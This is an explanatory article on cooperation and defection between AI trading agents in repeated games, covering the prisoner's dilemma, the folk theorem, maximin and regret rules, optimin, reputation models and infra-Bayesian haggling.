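# Cooperation and Defection Among AI Agents in Repeated Games

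## How repeated games work and what each player can guarantee itself

Two AI agents that trade for different owners and expect to deal with each other again are in a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game round after round and remember the earlier rounds. Suppose one agent buys parts for a manufacturer and the other sells them for a supplier. On each order, the seller's agent can ship the promised grade or substitute a cheaper one, and the buyer's agent can pay in full or contest part of the bill. Both owners do well if both agents deal honestly, but either owner does better on that one order if its own agent cheats. Game theorists say that an agent cooperates when it deals honestly and defects when it cheats.

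Markets of this sort are starting to appear. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe a new economic layer in which agents transact and coordinate at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. In the trial behind Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought in a book, chatted briefly with the model Claude about what they like to read, and sent an agent to haggle with other people's agents. How guarded such an agent should be is an open design question. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French report from October 2026 that draws on the Financial Times, Anthropic has been trying to work out how much its agents should distrust the AI they are negotiating with, without becoming paranoid.

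An owner presumably wants its agent to avoid bad outcomes, and one way to build such an agent is to have it consider the worst that could follow from each option. If the agent deals honestly, the worst outcome is that its partner cheats. Does such an agent therefore defect on every order and lose the gains that made the trade worthwhile?

### A single round

The table below assigns numerical payoffs to the example. In each cell, the first payoff goes to the player choosing the row and the second to the other player.

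| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker contributed the story of two prisoners. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it gives a player 1 more whatever the other player does.

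If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Not every problem of cooperation is this harsh. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs:

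| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting, so neither gains by abandoning a cooperative partner. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The obstacle to hunting stag is doubt about what the other hunter will do. A hunter who expects the other to join with probability p gets 4p on average from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so the stag is worth trying only if p is at least 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, should hunt hare. This makes both hunting hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player has no reason to cooperate even when certain that the other will.

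### The weight of the future

Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the current one. δ can represent impatience or the probability that another round follows, and the mathematics is practically the same. If δ is that probability, a value of 0.9 means the players can expect ten rounds on average, including the current one. An agent whose owner might switch suppliers at any moment has a low δ.

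If a player receives u₀ now, u₁ in the next round and so on, the normalised payoff is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ puts it on the same scale as the payoff from a single round. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), a player who gets 2 in every round has a normalised payoff of 2.

A strategy in a repeated game prescribes a move after every possible history, so there are enormously many strategies, but theorists can explain a lot with just a few. *Always defect* ignores the history. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

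Suppose both players use grim trigger. As long as neither strays, each gets 2. A player thinking of straying would get 3 in the current round, which carries weight 1 − δ. From the next round on the other player defects forever, the best available reply is to defect as well, and that brings 1 per round with total weight δ. Cooperation holds if

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the player faces the same comparison whenever it gets there.

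How patient players must be to sustain cooperation depends on the payoff matrix. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, shows that trigger strategies can sustain cooperation if the discount factor δ is at least M/(M + m), where M is the most a player can gain by defecting once and m is the least it then loses in each later round. With the payoffs used here, M and m are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2. In one of the slides' examples, defecting on a cooperator yields 10 and mutual cooperation yields 3, so the one-off gain is 7, the loss is 2 per round, and the players need a δ of at least 7/9. They could do better than steady cooperation in that game by taking turns exploiting each other, for an average near 5, whereas turn-taking averages only about 1.5 with the payoffs used here. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer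 and Oesterheld, 2023), an agenda for the game theory of advanced AI agents, uses payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, which lower the threshold to 1/3.

No strategy can sustain cooperation in equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Below it, both players defect in every period of every equilibrium, while at exactly 1/2 many new equilibria appear at once. For the payoffs used here, the result follows because a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Let G be the total of a player's cooperation from now on, with later rounds discounted, so that the player loses G by cooperating. The other player's current move is the same either way, so the reward for cooperating must come from the next round on. That reward is worth 2δ times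 the other player's own total at that point, and it must be at least G. If 2δ is less than 1, the other player's total next round must therefore be at least 1/(2δ) times G, the first player's total in the round after that must be larger again by the same factor, and so on. But no total can exceed 1/(1 − δ), the value of cooperating in every round, so G must be zero.

A player using grim trigger would carry out its threat, because once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by stopping alone. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect when the strategies remain best replies after every history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. If one player defects once by accident, the other retaliates under tit-for-tat, and the two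 then take turns defecting forever. The retaliator gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth 3/(1 + δ). That is less than 2 whenever δ is above 1/2, so the retaliator would have done better to keep cooperating. Grim trigger's threat is credible, but a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good.

### Why a known last round undoes the argument

All of this assumes the players never know when they have reached the last round. Suppose instead that the contract runs for exactly twelve orders. Both agents defect on the twelfth, as they would in a single round, because there is no later cooperation to protect. Both know this at the eleventh order, and nothing they do there can change it, so they defect on the eleventh too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first. Theorists call this backward induction, and Fudenberg and Maskin cite the result as the classic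 case of a long but finite game with far fewer equilibria than an infinite one.

Backward induction works even if the players don't know which round is last, as long as it is common knowledge that the game cannot go beyond some maximum length. The induction then starts from that maximum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who can safely calculate that they will never conduct more than a trillion transactions. Backward induction has no starting point if the game continues after each round with a constant probability δ below 1, because the chance of another round stays the same however long the game has lasted, so there is no maximum length.

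Backward induction is also fragile because it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. A slight suspicion that the other player might reward cooperation can make it rational to cooperate for most of a long finite game. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, with a suitable small chance of "irrational" play, a long finite game can come close to any of the payoffs available in the endless one. Which payoffs it approaches depends on the kind of irrationality assumed. Backward induction doesn't rule out cooperation in the stag hunt, because hunting stag is an equilibrium of a single round, so two hunters who trust each other can do it even on the last day.

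### Security levels and the folk theorem

An agent that wants to avoid bad outcomes can use the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst possible result is best. The payoff this guarantees, whatever the other player does, is the player's security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst result is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the security level is 1 per round. Randomising does not raise it, because a player that cooperates with probability p averages only 1 − p against a defector. In the stag hunt above, hunting hare guarantees 3.

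Fudenberg and Maskin define a player's "reservation value" as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it replies as well as it can. With two players who may randomise, this equals the security level, but with three or more it can be higher. The reservation value is central to the main theorem about repeated games because it limits how severely the others can punish a player. Theorists named this result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it.

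In rough terms, the theorem for two players covers any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the game's outcomes could produce and that gives each player more than its security level. For each such pair, some equilibrium of the repeated game delivers it if the players are patient enough. The proof generalises grim trigger. The players follow a plan that produces the chosen payoffs, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player down to its security level forever. A patient player keeps to the plan because the gain from one good round is smaller than the loss from being held to its security level in all later rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in two-player games, subgame-perfect equilibria can also deliver these payoffs, with punishments that last only a set number of periods.

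Mutual cooperation at 2 each satisfies the theorem's conditions, but so do much less attractive arrangements. In one five-round cycle, both players cooperate for three rounds, then the first defects for two while the second keeps cooperating. The first player averages about 2.4 and the second about 1.2. A patient second player accepts this because the alternative is 1 per round forever. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, because a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than defect.

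The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible between patient, self-interested players, but gives no reason to expect it. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this the problem of equilibrium selection and give it as one reason why repetition is not a satisfactory solution for AI agents. Two agents from different developers could each play an equilibrium strategy and still do badly if the strategies belong to different equilibria.

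A small version of the problem shows what is at stake. Let each player choose once, at the start, between grim trigger and always defect, and let δ be 0.9. The normalised payoffs for the whole repeated game are then:

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2, 2 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| **Always defect** | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat gives the same figures. For any δ between 1/2 and 1, the game now has the structure of a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, with always defect as the hare, the safe choice. A player who thinks its partner is equally likely to use either strategy should pick always defect if δ is below 2/3 and grim trigger if it is above. At 0.9 the case for grim trigger looks very strong, because compared with always defect it loses a tenth of a point against a partner who always defects and gains eight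 tenths against one who plays grim trigger.

The maximin rule still picks always defect here, since 1 is more than 0.9. Whether that is sensible depends on the other player. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a rational opponent will try to push the player's score down, so it makes sense to plan for the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the rule makes less sense in games like the stag hunt, where a rational partner may be happy to see the other do well. The supplier's agent in the opening example, for instance, has no interest in ruining a manufacturer it hopes to sell to next month.

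## A player that always plans for the worst case

Suppose the manufacturer's agent must choose between tit-for-tat and always defect before the first order. It knows that the supplier's agent plays one of these two strategies, but not which. As before, each player gets 2 if both play tit-for-tat and 1 if both always defect. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which has a normalised value of δ. The defector gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which has a normalised value of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ.

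### Maximin, expected value and regret

For every δ below 1, the worst payoff for tit-for-tat is δ and the worst for always defect is 1, because its other possible payoff, 3 − 2δ, is above 1. A maximin player therefore chooses always defect. Randomising between the two strategies doesn't change this, since any chance of playing tit-for-tat lowers the payoff against a defector.

If δ is the chance of another round, we can compare the strategies in undiscounted points. Against a defector, tit-for-tat scores one point less than always defect, however long the game lasts, because it loses that point in the first round. Against tit-for-tat, always defect gains one point over tit-for-tat in the first round and loses one in each later round. At δ = 0.9 the expected number of later rounds is nine, so always defect ends up 8 points behind on average. At δ = 0.6 it is one and a half, so always defect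 ends up half a point behind. A maximin player refuses to risk the single point in either case, and would still refuse if it expected a thousand more rounds.

An agent that maximises expected value needs a belief. If it thinks the other plays tit-for-tat with probability p, it expects 2p + δ(1 − p) from tit-for-tat and (3 − 2δ)p + (1 − p) from always defect. Tit-for-tat is better when

p > (1 − δ)/δ.

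At δ = 0.6, the agent must think tit-for-tat more than 2/3 likely before it cooperates. At δ = 0.9, a probability above 1/9 is enough. At δ = 0.5, the threshold reaches 1, so no belief justifies cooperating.

Minimax regret is another cautious rule. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) credits it to Leonard Savage. The regret of a choice is how much less it earns than the best choice would have earned against the same opponent, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Tit-for-tat has a regret of 1 − δ if the other player is a defector. Always defect has a regret of 2 − (3 − 2δ) = 2δ − 1 if the other player plays tit-for-tat. Minimax regret favours tit-for-tat once δ exceeds 2/3, because the second regret is then larger.

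| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat, δ = 0.6** | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Always defect, δ = 0.6** | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Tit-for-tat, δ = 0.9** | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Always defect, δ = 0.9** | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The switch comes at the same δ as for a player who thinks both opponents equally likely, because the two rules always agree when there are two options and two possible opponents. A player that randomises can slightly lower its worst-case regret. It plays tit-for-tat with probability 8/9 at δ = 0.9 and 1/3 at δ = 0.6.

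An owner who asks for a cautious agent therefore also needs to say which worst case it should avoid. Both rules ignore probabilities and plan for a worst case, but a maximin player tries to avoid a low payoff, while a minimax-regret player tries to avoid a large missed opportunity. In a long relationship, the missed opportunity is the much larger loss.

### Which opponents count as possible

The maximin choice also depends on which opponents the player considers possible. Suppose the buyer's agent is sure that the supplier's agent plays either tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Against both, tit-for-tat gets 2 and always defect gets 3 − 2δ. Tit-for-tat is therefore better against either opponent when δ is above 1/2, so even a maximin player cooperates.

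Adding a third possible opponent can easily reverse that conclusion. Suppose a perverse agent cooperates in the first round, then cooperates forever if the other player defected in that round and defects forever if the other player cooperated. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat averages only 1.01 against it, while always defect gets 3. Always defect still does no worse than the 1.2 it gets against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so the maximin player goes back to defecting. It is hard to see why anyone would build the perverse agent, but the maximin rule counts it as fully as any other opponent on the list.

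There is a middle way between a single belief and no belief at all. Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, describes the approach of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose cautious decision maker holds a whole set of beliefs and judges each option by the least favourable one. In the two-opponent example the least favourable belief is always the one that makes tit-for-tat least likely. Such an agent cooperates if even its lowest estimate is above (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9 it only has to be confident that more than one supplier in nine plays tit-for-tat. The maximin rule is the special case in which the lowest estimate is zero. (Infra-Bayesian agents are related, but put a prior over several hypotheses and assume the worst only within each.)

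A maximin player's behavior also depends on which strategies it can choose from. Consider a strategy that defects in the first round and keeps defecting if its partner also defected in that round. Otherwise, it cooperates for two rounds and then plays tit-for-tat. Against a defector it gets 1 in every round, just as always defect does. Against tit-for-tat it gets 3, then 0 when the other retaliates, then 2 per round, which averages 1.92 at both δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. In effect, the gain from its first defection offsets what it can lose by cooperating. The maximin rule ranks this strategy level with always defect, so a maximin player with a free choice of strategies does not have to defect against everyone.

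A maximin player can never be the first to cooperate, though. It has to secure an average of 1 against a partner that always defects, and a single cooperative move would take it below that. Two maximin players therefore both start by defecting. Neither ever gains enough to offset the loss from a cooperative move, so they defect forever, whatever the value of δ.

### Reputation among partners who never meet again

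Many agents in a market will not meet the same partner twice, so their incentive to cooperate comes from what the next partner hears about them. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, study almost the simplest version of this. Each agent acts once when young and once when old, and a young agent always meets an old one from another group. An agent that defects on a cooperating partner gets a stigma that only its next partner sees. All other agents have a clear record. An old agent has no next partner, so only what an agent does when young can have consequences.

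A share π of the agents are honest. They cooperate with anyone whose record is clear and defect against anyone with a stigma. The rest are strategic, and their payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

Because b is above 1, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. An agent that cooperates while its partner defects suffers a loss ℓ, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each agent and known only to that agent. Strategic agents always defect when old. They also defect when young if their old partner has a stigma, because that partner must be strategic and will defect. Strategic young agents have a real decision to make only when their old partner has a clear record.

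Let h be the probability that this partner is honest, and q the probability that the agent's own next partner will cooperate if the agent keeps a clear record. If the old partner is honest, defecting brings b today instead of 1, but the stigma costs the agent the bq it could otherwise expect in old age. If the old partner is strategic, it defects, so cooperating costs ℓ. The agent's record stays clear either way, because defecting on a defector leaves no stigma. Cooperating is worthwhile if

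h(1 − b + bq) ≥ (1 − h)ℓ.

Strategic agents cooperate if their ℓ is below a cutoff x and defect if it is above. Both h and q depend on how many strategic agents cooperate, so x must be consistent with the h and q it produces. With b = 1.5 and 40% of agents honest, the cutoff is about 0.41, so roughly two in five strategic young agents cooperate with a clear partner. A clear record is mild evidence of honesty, because some strategic agents pick up a stigma and honest agents never do. About 47% of old agents with a clear record are honest.

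When the gain from cheating is larger, expectations can decide the outcome. With b = 3 and 60% honest agents, there is one equilibrium in which no strategic young agent cooperates with clear partners and another in which all of them do. A tipping point lies between them, at a cutoff of about 0.24. If agents expect less cooperation than that, their best replies move towards no cooperation, and if they expect more, towards full cooperation. Raising the honest share to 65% lowers the tipping point to about 0.06, which makes the cooperative equilibrium easier to reach, even though measured cooperation at the tipping point falls.

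Li and Lukyanov then replace expected payoffs with a worst-case rule. The strategic young agent judges each action by the worst type of partner it might be facing, and takes q as given. Defecting brings b against an honest partner and bq against a strategic one, so the worst case is bq. Cooperating brings 1 + bq or −ℓ + bq, so the worst case is −ℓ + bq. Defecting is better by ℓ, so every strategic young agent with a positive ℓ defects, and the cutoff is 0 (Proposition 6.1).

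Both worst cases involve a strategic partner, with whom the agent's reputation is never at stake. The worst-case rule depends only on these cases, so giving the future more weight cannot help, and the cutoff is 0 at every δ. Under expected payoffs, patience matters a great deal. In the example with b = 1.5 and 40% honest agents, weighting old age by δ = 0.9 cuts the cutoff from 0.41 to about 0.19, and strategic cooperation disappears when δ is 5/6 or below. It also disappears if one stigma in six is cleared before the next match.

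Minimax regret again gives a different answer. An agent's regret is ℓ if it cooperates with a strategic partner and 1 − b + bq if it defects on an honest one. In the same example, if no strategic young agents cooperate, q is 0.4 and the regret from defecting is 0.1, so agents with ℓ below 0.1 start to cooperate. That raises q, which raises the regret from defecting, and so on until all strategic young agents cooperate. This is more cooperation than expected payoffs support, so minimax regret can also make agents too trusting.

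### When two maximin players beat Nash play

Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a different defense of maximin. They consider people who see the world as zero-sum and might therefore use maximin in every dealing, including those where both sides could gain. They argue that such people need not do worse than players of a Nash equilibrium, contrary to the usual view. No equilibrium gives a player less than its security level, but that level is only the least a maximin strategy can bring. The actual payoff depends on the other player, and two maximin players may both get more than their security levels.

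One of their games shows this with only two actions for one player and three for the other:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

The row player could get 0 from Top if the other plays Middle, and 0 from Bottom if the other plays Right. It protects itself best by playing Top a third of the time and Bottom two-thirds, which guarantees it an average of 2/3. The column player's safest choice is Left, which always gives it at least 1. When both use these maximin strategies, each gets an average of 7/3. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the row player mixes its two actions evenly and gets an average of 3/2, while the column player mixes Left and Right evenly and gets an average of 2.

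The column player does not use Middle in either case, but its availability changes the outcome because the row player guards against it by playing Bottom more often. This benefits both players when the column player chooses Left. Without Middle, the row player's maximin strategy would be to play Top three-quarters of the time, and each player would get only 3/2. The better result with Middle breaks down if the column player foresees the row player's mix, because it would then switch to Right and get 8/3, leaving the row player with its guaranteed 2/3.

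In *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, Ismail (2022) calls it well known that a pair of maximin strategies can never Pareto dominate a Nash equilibrium, that is, leave at least one player better off and none worse off. The claim is true of the payoffs the players are guaranteed, but this game is a counterexample for the payoffs they actually receive.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that games like this one, in which both players do better under mutual maximin than in any Nash equilibrium, exist and keep this property under small changes to the payoffs exactly when both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. This rules out two-by-two games such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where maximin and Nash players both defect. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma gives each player far more than three strategies, but mutual maximin still does not beat every Nash equilibrium,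 because two maximin players never start to cooperate, while patient players have equilibria worth 2 each.

Their case for maximin is stronger where players struggle to coordinate. In a larger game with two equilibria, each player can guarantee itself 2 by playing maximin. If both aim for an equilibrium but each picks one at random, they choose different ones half the time and average 1.75. Conitzer and Oesterheld raise the same kind of worry about agents from different developers. A maximin player also needs to know only its own payoffs, which helps when the other agent's owner keeps its costs secret.

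This doesn't make maximin the better rule in general. Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all the symmetric games with three actions per player in which payoffs only rank the outcomes, and found neither rule better on balance. They refute the claim that maximin always hurts the people who use it. But it does hurt them in some games, including the one the supplier and the manufacturer are playing.

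### Counting only the deviations that pay

Ismail, an economist at King's College London, keeps the worst-case reasoning but considers fewer cases possible. The maximin rule allows for an opponent that, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's words, is "guided by the desire to inflict a loss". Ismail assumes instead that players do not harm themselves to harm others.

The resulting rule, called optimin, applies to agreements instead of single strategies. An agreement is any non-binding plan that assigns a strategy to each player. Its value to a player is the lowest payoff that player could get by keeping to it, assuming the other player either keeps to it too or switches to a strategy that strictly increases their own payoff. An agreement is an optimin if no alternative raises one player's value without lowering another's.

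Ismail illustrates this with a game in which each player picks one of three actions, A, B or C, without randomising:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 105 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 210, 0 |
| **C** | 105, 100 | 0, 210 | 95, 95 |

If both players agree to play A, the column player could gain 5 by switching to C, but the row player would still get 100. A switch to B would leave the row player with nothing, but the column player would also lose 100, so it does not count. The game is symmetric, so the agreement is worth 100 to both. An agreement to play C would give each player 95, but it is worth 0 because either player could switch to B, get 210 and leave the other with nothing. Both playing A is the only optimin. The maximin rule cannot distinguish between the actions, since each could bring 0, and in the only Nash equilibrium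 both play B and get 5 each.

Ismail proves that optimin reduces to maximin if every deviation counts, profitable or not. Players using optimin also never have to accept less than a Nash equilibrium gives them. No one has a profitable deviation at an equilibrium, so the equilibrium's value to each player equals that player's payoff, and a search for the best values can only match or improve on it. Ismail calls this "super-Nash performance" in *Super-Nash Performance* (2025), published in the *International Economic Review*.

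In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, optimin still recommends defection. An agreement to cooperate has a value of 0, because the other player gains by defecting and leaves the cooperator with nothing, while mutual defection has a value of 1. In a long finite game, optimin can recommend cooperation instead. Ismail uses a 100-round game that gives each player 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who agree on tit-for-tat get 300 points each. A player can gain by defecting in the last round, but by then the other has already collected 297. Backward induction leads to defection in every round and a total of 100 each.

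The figure of 297 is slightly too high. A player could also defect in the first round, accept the retaliation in the second, and finish with 301, leaving its partner with 296. But a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 5 points behind its opponent, the gap created by one cheated round. The opponent gains by deviating only if it scores more than 300, so the tit-for-tat player always keeps more than 295. In the twelve-order contract, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, the same reasoning guarantees a tit-for-tat player more than 21, compared with 12 for mutual defection.

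With T rounds to go, that guarantee is 2T − 3, compared with T from defecting. The advantage shrinks as the end approaches and is gone when three rounds remain. Ismail points out that people behave roughly this way in experiments, cooperating more at the start of longer games and less towards the end. Something similar happens in the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 100. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets a bonus and the other loses the same amount. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2. With a bonus of 2, the only profitable way to undercut an agreement on 100 is to name 99, which leaves the other player with 97, so optimin favours 100. With a large bonus it favours 2, and people in experiments also name lower numbers when the bonus is larger. This match doesn't show that people reason this way,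 but the Nash equilibrium doesn't account for the change in their behaviour, since it is 2 whatever the bonus.

King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* presents optimin as a way for AI systems to guarantee successful outcomes even when other players act opportunistically. This guarantee holds only against opportunists who start from the same agreement and leave it for a profit. An agent that always defects earns 104 against tit-for-tat over Ismail's 100 rounds, far less than the 300 it could have had, so optimin excludes its behaviour as implausible. But always defecting is a good reply to a partner that is expected to defect, and a developer might well ship an agent that expects this. Against such an agent, tit-for-tat would get 99, which is far below 295 but only one point less than the 100 from defecting throughout.

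## Infra-Bayesian agents that lower their demands until they agree

Optimin protects a player only against the opponents it counts as plausible. Infra-Bayesianism rules out no opponent. An infra-Bayesian agent holds many hypotheses about the other player, gives each a weight, and assumes the worst only about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, so it doesn't plan only for the worst possible opponent. The approach dates from 2020, when Vanessa Kosoy, now at the Technion in Haifa, and the pseudonymous Diffractor laid its foundations in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They mentioned multi-agent theory as one of its more speculative applications.

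### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can fix some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the manufacturer's agent might consider the hypothesis that the supplier ships the promised grade whenever the last bill was paid in full. This hypothesis leaves open when the parts will arrive and what the supplier does after a contested bill. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about both, meaning it assigns them no probabilities.

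Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give the formal version for a simple setting in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. A hypothesis assigns each possible action a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, an adversary may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice can change from round to round. If every set contains only one distribution, the hypothesis is an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis.

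To evaluate a plan, the agent takes the lowest expected payoff that each hypothesis allows and then averages these figures using its prior weights. If ζ(h) is the weight of hypothesis h, the value of a plan is

the sum over all h of ζ(h) × (the lowest expected payoff of the plan under h).

The strict maximin player of the previous section puts all its weight on the hypothesis that the other player might do anything. Suppose an agent instead puts weight p on the hypothesis that the other player plays tit-for-tat and 1 − p on the hypothesis that allows anything. In the worst case under the second hypothesis, the agent gets the same payoffs as it would against a partner that always defects, so the earlier threshold still applies. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat is better than always defecting if p is above 1/9. The second hypothesis still allows an opponent that punishes cooperation and rewards defection,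 but that possibility alone no longer determines the agent's choice.

Kosoy says infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst only about what they have no way of learning, and so denies that they plan for the worst case. A person could always have a stroke in the next few seconds, and a strict maximin planner would have to arrange everything around that. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, learn over time that the limit holds, and plan accordingly.

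This reply works if the prior gives the useful hypotheses enough weight. In the example, an agent that gives tit-for-tat a weight of 1/10 still prefers always defecting, as the maximin player does. But a longer horizon could change this agent's preference, and not the maximin player's, because the threshold weight falls as δ rises.

### The grain-of-truth problem

*Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of work on the subject, describes the use of incomplete hypotheses as an answer to the "grain-of-truth" problem. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict its partner only if its prior gives positive probability to what the partner really does. This grain of truth is hard to arrange when the partner is also a learner.

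Suppose two agents each believe, with equal probability, that the other plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates. At δ = 0.9, each should defect in the first round to find out which. If the other plays tit-for-tat, the agent loses a point or two while restoring cooperation. If the other always cooperates, the agent can defect forever and gain a point in every round. So both defect, but neither strategy opens with defection. Each agent has therefore seen something to which it gave probability zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update on it.

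Adding "defects once to see what happens" to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the best way to learn, and the new way of learning may also be missing from the list. Kosoy and Pathak illustrate the general problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's then has to be outside it, and Alice faces an opponent whose strategy she has ruled out. They describe the search for a general and natural class that contains its own learner as still open in October 2026. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proposed using "reflective oracles" to solve the problem, but this requires all the agents to settle on the same solution from an enormous number of possible ones, which is hard to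 expect of agents from different developers.

An agent can hold a true partial hypothesis about another agent as complicated as itself. For example, "the other player cooperates as long as I do" may be true of a partner whose inner workings are far too complex to model.

### Acting on the most rewarding hypothesis

What happens when two such agents meet repeatedly? The main attempt at an answer is *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), which a LessWrong user named hannagabor posted on 20 May 2024. The author wrote it during a scholarship at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, and expanded a draft by Kosoy. Each player in the post knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the other's, and starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the other player. The lists and the prior weights may differ between players. Each then follows the same procedure:

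1. Find the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Of these, keep the ones with the highest value.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to the prior weights.
4. Work out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow the policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis, then go back to step 1.

The value of a hypothesis is the payoff that the best policy guarantees if the hypothesis is true. The agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, but it chooses between hypotheses optimistically, always acting on the one with the highest value and using the prior only to break ties. This rule differs from the averaging rule above and belongs to a family of learning algorithms called upper confidence bound, which try whatever could still turn out to be best. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* names the reliance on this particular family as the biggest obstacle to calling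 the result natural.

Each hypothesis is a small machine with a finite number of states. For each state and each move the agent could make, the machine lists the moves that the other player might make in response, and a fixed rule gives the next state. Tit-for-tat needs only two states. The post calls these machines "sharp" because they list possible moves without giving probabilities. A single move that isn't on the list therefore refutes a hypothesis for good. Every agent's hypotheses include one called ⊤, or "top", which has one state and allows every move. Nothing can refute it, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the value of ⊤ is 1 and its best policy is to defect.

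In one example, an agent considers three hypotheses: its partner always cooperates (worth 3), its partner plays tit-for-tat (worth 2 to a patient agent), and ⊤. The partner actually plays tit-for-tat. The agent starts with the most rewarding hypothesis, so it defects and earns 3. When it defects again, the partner retaliates, and the agent earns 1 and drops the hypothesis. It then acts on the tit-for-tat hypothesis and cooperates. It earns nothing in the third round, because the partner is still retaliating, and 2 in every later round. Its average payoff is about 1.85 at δ = 0.9 and about 1.98 at δ = 0.99, compared with 2 if it had cooperated from the start.

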